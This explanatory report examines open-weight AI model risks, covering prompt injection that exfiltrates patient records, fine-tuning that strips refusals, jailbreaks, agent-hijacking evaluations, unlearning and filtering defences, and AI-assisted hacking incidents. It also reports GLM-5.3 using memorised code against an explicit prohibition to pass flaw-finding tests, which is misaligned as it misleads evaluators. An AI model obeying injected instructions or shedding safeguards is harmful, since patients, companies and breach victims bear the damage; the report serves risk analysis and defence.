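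The text that comes back can be dangerous too. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, document or image, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A page about a drug might contain a hidden instruction to include the patient's full record in the next search. To steal data this way, an attacker needs a model that can access private data, reads text the attacker can influence, and can send information out.

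The clinic can prevent the theft by removing any of these. It could replace the web search with a downloaded drug database, or allow connections only to a short list of trusted addresses. It could also have a person approve each outgoing request, though people who approve hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them. Hidden instructions in a letter may still lead a fully isolated model to write a misleading summary, but the model can't send the patient's record to anyone.

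### The costs of isolation

A clinic that runs its own model must do work that a provider would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) lists access control, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and policy enforcement as tasks for organisations that run the model themselves. A large hospital may have the staff for this. A small clinic may well be worse at it than a good hosting company, and if its server is online, patients' data could be safer with the host.

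Security fixes also take more effort offline. A provider can patch its servers overnight for every customer. With an isolated machine, someone has to learn of the fix, download it on another computer, check its hash or signature, carry it over on a drive and install it. The drive can also carry malware. New inference software can slightly change the model's answers, for example by handling the chat template differently, so the clinic should repeat its tests after an update even if the weights are the same.

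Isolation also removes outside monitoring. As AISI points out, a developer can watch for misuse and ban users only while it controls access to the model, so criminals with private copies avoid monitoring too. If an employee at the clinic used the model at night to search a neighbour's medical records, nobody outside would notice. The clinic would have to detect this from its own logs. Ollama doesn't ask for a login, so unless the clinic adds one, the logs may not show which employee was responsible. They may also contain patient data from the prompts, so the clinic has to encrypt them, restrict who can read them and delete them on schedule.

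## What happens to safeguards once weights are public

Running a model offline gives a criminal the same privacy it gives a clinic. Whether the model will help the criminal depends on which of the developer's safeguards are included in the download and how hard they are to remove.

### Two layers of safeguards

Suppose someone asks a closed model for help breaking into a hospital's network. A filter may block the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse, or a second filter may block the answer. The developer may also notice several suspicious requests from one account and ban it. Of these protections, only the refusal comes from the weights. The filters, the monitoring and the ban are system-level safeguards, which the developer runs on its own servers.

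| Safeguard | Where it is | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Still there, until someone trains it away |
| Ignorance of a dangerous subject | In the weights | Still there, and harder to undo |
| Input and output filters | In separate software | Absent, unless the developer publishes them and the user keeps them on |
| Monitoring and account bans | On the developer's servers | Absent |

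A company that wants to protect its customers will probably use a filter if the developer publishes one with the weights. In a paper on 16 open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, Casper and colleagues consider such tools valuable but point out that anyone who runs the model can easily turn them off. Hosting companies can also filter requests and ban customers, but a banned customer can go to a less careful host or download the weights.

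### Why the developer can't repair or recall a released model

Once people run their own copies, the developer can no longer monitor their use, ban them or make them switch to a corrected version. Someone who benefits from a flaw can keep the old weights. Taking the model off the download page makes it harder to find but has no effect on existing copies, of which there may be many. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million monthly downloads of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face alone. In Anthropic's reply to the open letter, Amodei gave much the same reasons for thinking open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones.

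The safeguards on closed models fail too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that filters are unlikely to stop every attack. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models on the developer's servers, and researchers have used these services to undermine a model's safety training. Once the developer notices a problem, though, it can ban the customer, update a filter or retrain the model, and changes to the filter or model reach every user at once. The developer can't take back answers the model has already given, but an attacker who relied on that weakness has to find another. A safeguard in an open-weight model has to work for as long as people use the model, even against attacks invented after its release.

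### How easily people can remove refusals

Refusal training falls far short of that standard. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. The team applied nine kinds of modification to each model, trying 40 settings for each kind, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. To score high, an answer had to be compliant, specific and convincing. The team counted only modified models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

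For each of the 21 models, at least one modification produced a score above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials, a 32-billion-weight model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-weight model 0.93, so larger models don't seem safer.

These results are more worrying because the researchers limited how much ability the modified models could lose. With that limit, the models stayed nearly as capable as the originals. When the researchers dropped the limit and looked only for the most compliant version of Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%, and a model that knows so little isn't much use to a criminal.

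Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. Casper and colleagues say that even an attack with thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to do even this, because they can download one that a skilled person has already modified and uploaded. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release.

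### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), completed on 8 July, examined a leading open-weight model as its developer released it. Z.ai published the weights on 16 June. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own cloud servers, using an 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to offer that version to its customers. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published test results to check that neither the quantization nor its own settings made the model noticeably worse.

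CAISI first measured what the model can do. For these tests, it turned off the three American models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. The figures are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known browser flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
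| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

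On three sets of competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, about the same as the other models. CAISI concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI judged it roughly level overall with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and roughly level in hacking with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test.

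CAISI then tested the safeguards and compared them with those of GPT-5.5, recent versions of Claude Opus, and two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. It tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus with the filters that the public gets, but added no filters to the open-weight models, since someone who downloads them gets none.

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most of them under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which also tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building working attacks without any openly malicious framing. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models but more often than the American ones, and it gave more relevant detail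 than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct.

In the agent hijacking tests, the model worked as an assistant in a simulated office, with access to invented emails, calendars and documents. CAISI hid malicious instructions in this material, using four tasks an attacker might want done and three hiding places. The best of 31 publicly known attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran a program that kept devising new attacks against each model, but only for one task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American models.

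The biology comparison is fair for a company that plans to run GLM-5.2 without a filter. It doesn't establish that Z.ai's refusal training is worse than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because the American companies' filters may have blocked some of the questions. More seriously, CAISI tested no version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. It calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, and adds that safeguards, however robust, "can be circumvented when self-hosted". So the refusal rates mainly show how GLM-5.2 responds to people who make little effort to get around its safeguards.

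The hijacking results should be more useful after release than the refusal results, because resistance to hijacking protects the company using the model, which therefore has no reason to remove it. Refusals restrict the user to protect other people. An attacker who sends the company a malicious email can't alter its copy of GLM-5.2, but can download another copy and practise on it until an attack works.

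### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Because people can easily train a model to stop refusing, some researchers try to keep it from learning dangerous information in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues did this by removing such material from the data before training. They used biology questions as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, though the questions themselves are not especially dangerous.

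Their filter has two stages. In the first, software searched the training data for key terms that a language model had taken from documents on the subject, and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. This cleared more than 90% of the documents. In the second stage, a small classifier could check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

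The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack throughout its 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had lasted several hundred steps at most. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities, but they concede that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

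This is the most durable protection anyone has demonstrated for open weights, but it has several weaknesses.

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. When the researchers supplied the abstract of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well.
- It doesn't work for everything. Filtering out toxic text does not reliably produce a model that refuses to be toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies.
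- Some knowledge is too useful to remove. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking as an open problem because it overlaps so much with defending computers.
- The developer has to choose what to remove before pretraining. If the filter turns out to have missed something, the developer may have to train the model again from the beginning.

Researchers disagree about how much the first weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. But a model might help by explaining a difficult paper or combining information from several. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search more effectively than novices, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may be less useful with a search tool than one that has it. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

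The absolute cost of the attack was also low. It took about 17 hours on two accelerators, or roughly $100 if each costs $3 an hour. Collecting suitable text may be the expensive part. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection that, together with its tests, had cost over $200,000 to create.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. For gpt-oss, it reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been halved, and found no substantial difference in biology. This is compatible with the more successful result, since half the biology papers will still contain most of the important facts. Filtering seems to work only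 when it is thorough, so a developer's statement that it filtered its data means little without details of what it removed.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge after training, which would save the developer from starting again. One leading method, circuit breaking, trains the model on harmful and harmless text at the same time. If h is the model's original list of activations for a piece of text and h′ is the new one, the training aims for:

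- h′ · h ≈ 0 on harmful text, so that the new activations are at right angles to the old ones and the model can no longer use what it knew;
- h′ ≈ h on harmless text, so that everything else stays the same.

In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering in ordinary use. Unlike filtering, it also kept the model from using dangerous information in the prompt. But the effect wore off quickly under fine-tuning, even on harmless text unrelated to biology, so a company could undo the protection by accident.

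Other unlearning methods have similar problems. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that outside testers have usually broken the best ones within several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Unlearning is probably easy to undo because it leaves most of the knowledge in the weights and only interferes with the model's access to it, which a little training restores.

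O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about the dangerous subject by mixing rewritten documents into the last phase of pretraining. This added no clear protection beyond filtering and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect the documents made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions.

Filtering and circuit breaking worked best together because each covers some of the other's weaknesses. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the relevant documents.

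### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare a model for the modifications that an attacker will make. In one version, the training program repeatedly attacks a copy of the model by fine-tuning it, and then adjusts the original weights so that the attack would have worked less well. In simplified form, it looks for weights w that minimise

loss on ordinary tasks with w + λ × harmfulness with A(w)

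where A(w) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, and λ sets how much ability the developer is willing to give up for protection.

Hossain and colleagues found that this method, TAR, had some effect but made the model much less accurate. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it lowered the worst score on harmful requests from 0.88 to 0.76. It also reduced the model's accuracy on the general test from about 45% to 18% before anyone had attacked it, so few people would choose it over an unprotected model.

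The researchers then applied seven hardening methods to each of three models. Four methods left the average score under attack within 0.04 of the unprotected model's on both instruction-tuned models. Two others cut the Llama models' accuracy on the general test to 7–9%, no better than guessing, and the models still complied with most harmful requests after an attack. TAR helped slightly on one model and had no effect on the other two.

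Some methods did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with only 2% harmful examples. After the researchers tuned one method, Booster, the score under this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against the full attack, no tuned method kept the score below 0.82.

These methods may therefore be worth developing to protect against accidents. Unlike a determined attacker, a bank that fine-tunes a model on customer conversations that happen to include a few harmful examples will not keep trying new settings until the safeguards fail. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods each train against a narrow range of attacks, and suggest that a wider range might produce more general resistance. They also acknowledge that there may be fundamental limits to what training after pretraining can remove.

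### Training dangerous knowledge into removable parts

Filtering forces a developer to give up knowledge that legitimate customers may want, such as the virology a vaccine researcher needs. Training one model with the subject and another without it would solve this, but doing so for several subjects would be extremely expensive. In its reply to the open letter, Anthropic describes modular training, which it studied with the company AE Studio, as a promising possible solution.

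Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe how it works. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a large block of weights that processes one token at a time. Their method, GRAM, adds a small extra block, or module, for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is then

core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where h is the input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During pretraining, a text about virology switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the core only some of the time. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in that module. Training on general text sometimes switches on a random module too, so that the core learns to work with or without it. Before publishing the weights, a developer could delete the virology module and keep the full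 model for approved customers.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, with little loss of general ability, and a single training run replaced five. Switching modules off worked better than filtering when half the training texts had no subject label. The model with its modules off then predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering, because the filter missed the unlabelled texts. The comparison between GRAM and filtering gave similar results in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

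Roland and colleagues tested hostile fine-tuning with only about 0.5 million tokens, a six-hundredth of the amount O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did, while the same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They also found that gradually turning a module back on fully restores the model's knowledge of the subject, so a leaked module would undo the protection for anyone who had the matching core.

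Subjects that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate. The researchers also tested no model close to the size of Kimi K3, which has 560 times as many weights as their largest. They measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't know whether later training stages, such as refusal training, would preserve the separation. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses this last problem for models made up of experts, like K3. It describes leaving the experts that hold hazardous knowledge in the model throughout fine-tuning, so that they absorb any new knowledge of the subject, and removing them just before release.

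Modular training may appeal to companies more than filtering does, because they could still sell the restricted knowledge. But it probably shares filtering's main weakness. A model without its virology module may still be able to use a virology paper that someone puts in the prompt.

### Testing the version an attacker would make

No safeguard in the weights is certain to last, so a developer should find out before release how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Testing only the finished model isn't enough, because attackers can change it. The best-known example of a more realistic test is OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss.

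OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the level of danger that OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also examines whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, a good training system and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. As this attacker might, they trained one version to stop refusing, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without any loss of general ability. They also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it a web browser and mixing in the anti-refusal examples. Separately, they trained it to be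 as capable as possible in hacking.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with a browser. On most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network break-ins without hints.

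OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, and the company released it. The decision seems reasonable given the evidence, and the method is much better than counting refusals, but the study can't establish the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the filtered material through further pretraining. They also didn't fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so they may have underestimated how dangerous those models already were.

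The result is also limited to what attackers could do in 2025. Better training data and tools have become available since then, and anyone can apply them to the same weights. Wallace and colleagues raise a related concern about comparing each new model only with existing ones. Each release in a series could add very little danger, but together they could reach a level that nobody would have accepted in one step.

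Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI set its own standard and made the decision without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Outsiders can run such tests after release, as TamperBench does, but by then it's too late to prevent it.

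### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also delay the irreversible step of publishing the weights. It might first give a small group access through its own servers, then open the service to the public, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Before publishing them, it can monitor use, improve the safeguards or cancel the release. Governments can also assess the model during this period, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3.

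Casper and colleagues suggest offering fine-tuning on the developer's servers during this period. The developer would let people fine-tune on any data, so that it could see what they try to turn the model into. This would be better evidence of what attackers might do than the developer's guesses, though people with something to hide may wait until the weights are released.

Developers can also release only part of a model. In a split deployment, users run some layers on their own machines and the developer runs the rest. The developer keeps some control, but the two sides have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if only a few are missing. Developers could instead publish encrypted weights that work only on inputs they have encrypted, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions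 of weights. A third option would tie the model to particular secure chips, which many users don't have. Under all three, users can't run the whole model independently, which is part of what people want from open weights.

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers might eventually give the weights of the most advanced models only to verified users for approved purposes. A hospital or university would keep more of the benefits, because it could inspect and run the model itself. However, any of these users could leak the weights, and the developer would then have no more control than if it had published them.

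## How much danger open weights add, and how much they help defenders

Removing a released model's refusals takes few resources, so a criminal who downloads the weights can use any of the model's abilities. But the criminal might have done the same damage with an older model, a closed model or no AI, so this alone doesn't show how much harm the release causes.

### Harm with the release minus harm without it

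The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds:

marginal risk = harm with the release − harm without it

The second term is the difficult one. It includes harm done with closed models whose filters someone has bypassed, with earlier open-weight models, and with ordinary hacking tools and search engines. Suppose criminals use a new model in 50 successful break-ins in a year, and could have managed 40 of them with other tools. The release added ten break-ins, although the news would probably link all 50 to the model. If companies used the same model to fix flaws that would have led to 15 other break-ins, the release reduced the total by five.

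The danger a release adds also depends on what other developers do. If a competitor would have published an equally capable model four months later, the release adds only about four months' worth of harm. But every developer in a series of releases can make that argument, which is why Wallace and colleagues worried about comparing each model only with its predecessors.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides the comparison into six steps. Child sexual abuse imagery is a good case to work through because the evidence of harm is unusually direct. This case involves image generators, not language models, but the reasoning is the same.

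1. Identify the threat. Someone with a home computer generates abuse images, sometimes of a real child whose photographs are online.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Without an open image generator, the same person could doctor photographs by hand, which takes skill and time. A closed generator has filters, and the company behind it can ban or report the user.
3. Examine the existing defences. Platforms compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A newly generated image isn't on the list.
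4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets abuse images taken down, studied one dark-web forum in 2023. In a single month, users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there. Analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and confirmed that 2,978 broke UK law. The charity found that offenders could legally download everything they needed and generate images offline, where nobody could detect it.
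5. Ask how easily society can defend itself against the added risk. Police can prosecute, websites can remove models that people have fine-tuned for abuse, and developers can filter the training data of future models. None of this affects the copies that offenders already have.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The charity's count covers one forum, and it can't establish how many of these images the same people would have made with other tools. The filters on closed generators sometimes fail too.

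Even so, the added risk looks large. These offenders benefit from being able to fine-tune a generator and run it in private, and the operator of a closed service can restrict both. Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about intimate images of adults made without their consent. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found the existing research insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

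### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

Much more evidence about hacking has appeared since 2024, but most of it measures ability rather than harm. Researchers give models hacking tasks and work out how long the best open-weight models take to match closed ones. This lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

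In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The main test had 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, and eight were meant for people with ten or more years in security. Each model got five attempts at every task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

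AISI also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, in which the model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to complete a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight because they come from only a few simulated networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

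The open-weight models were cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run of the long test cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could afford 11 runs with Opus or 840 with V4-Pro. Extra attempts help if a model sometimes succeeds, but not much if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. But the simulated networks had no security staff or defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will soon reproduce the unusually large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

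### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

On 23 July, four days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of the model. They used ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. It earns partial credit for milestones such as crashing the program or gaining the ability to read and change its memory. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

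K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Leading American models score around 76% to 78%, according to figures Z.ai later published. Partial credit makes K3 look better than it was. K3 never reached the last milestone on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the best American models reached it on 20 on average. By the same calculation as for clean safety tests, K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, even with no successes in 41 attempts.

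In the simulated network, K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. The two institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' full ability. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

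### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. During that time, the company tested and strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

GLM-5.3 has the same architecture as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its fine-tuning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but its ability to exploit them improved more than the company intended. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored far ahead of earlier open-weight models. CyberGym measures whether a model can find flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering an error. The figures are percentages.

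| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | – | – | 84.5 | 83.6 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 76.5 | 78.0 |

The same article suggests that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat, and cites K3's failure to execute code on any of the 41 flaws. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 soon weakened that argument. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview did so in 56. That difference could easily be chance. On a separate Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 did so in any.

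Anthropic's researchers also used the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several browser flaws and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a computer whose owner visited a malicious page. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, received public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. It combined the two into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40.

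In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model's release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with safeguards on. Z.ai's two weeks of extra work therefore did not produce robust refusals. The researchers also acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

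Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its assessment of GLM-5.3 calls for caution, but other testers support its view of the model's ability. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The security company Irregular said the same of the open-weight models it had tested, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the scenarios weren't identical, as The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes.

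### Why estimates of the lag differ

The lag is usually calculated as the date of the open-weight model minus the date of the first closed model that did equally well. The Straits Times reports that CAISI calculated a lag of about four months for GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI and got a longer lag for the same model.

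| Who measured it | Open-weight model | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
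| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

One reason for the spread is that hacking involves several skills. Epoch AI warns against confusing finding a flaw with developing an exploit for it. GLM-5.3 has no lag on CyberGym, which tests discovery, but is more than 20 points behind the best closed models on ExploitBench. The result of an index that combines both skills therefore depends on how much weight each receives.

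The gap between open and closed models also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. That puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind on that test. But it is far below Mythos 5, because closed models improved a great deal in those four months. The lag in months therefore doesn't measure how much more the best closed models can do.

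The measured lag between models depends on whether researchers count from a model's announcement, its general release or the publication of its weights. Z.ai's delay put two weeks between two of these dates. Mythos Preview never had a general release, because Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Measured from April, GLM-5.3 was months behind. But a criminal without access to Mythos Preview may have had no earlier model of that strength to use without safeguards, so the release of GLM-5.3 could have added more risk than a four-month lag suggests.

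Test scores can also misrepresent a model's skill. Irregular inserted flaws into well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. A model that has memorised the original program can compare it with the altered one, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular prohibited it. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so this doesn't necessarily change how far open models lag behind them, but scores on public software are a poor guide to how well a model could attack a company's private systems.

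Small differences between lag estimates probably mean nothing. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in one government evaluation and 24% in another. Developers also release models weeks or months apart, so a difference of a few points can change which closed model is the nearest match and shift the estimated lag by a month or two.

### The South Korean bank breaches

Critics' most prominent example of actual harm from hacking is a series of breaches at South Korean financial companies in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee calls the breaches an early warning in its November report with the Select Committee on China. Citing public reports, it describes an attacker using a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

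News coverage broadly confirms this. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reported that seven companies had lost data about more than 67,000 people, including incomes and national identity numbers. The attacker mostly avoided the banks' core networks and probed weaker systems used by employees, contractors and loan agents. Investigators found traces of ARTEX on a server that the attacker probably used. ARTEX is a program that can scan systems for weaknesses and plan attacks with the help of a language model.

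The evidence about which models the attacker used comes from CrowdStrike, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). The attacker had left folders of session records and settings open to the internet. These files indicate that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that the attacker asked where criminals usually sell Korean data.

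Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. CrowdStrike thinks the person probably speaks Chinese and wants money, but the personal details in one session were inconsistent, giving an age of 26 and a birth date in 2007. It is unclear how much of the work the models did. A government official called the use of ARTEX "highly likely", but the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, told The Korea Times that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan attacks on this scale. That is a reasonable argument that AI saved time, but stolen passwords from earlier leaks may also have helped.

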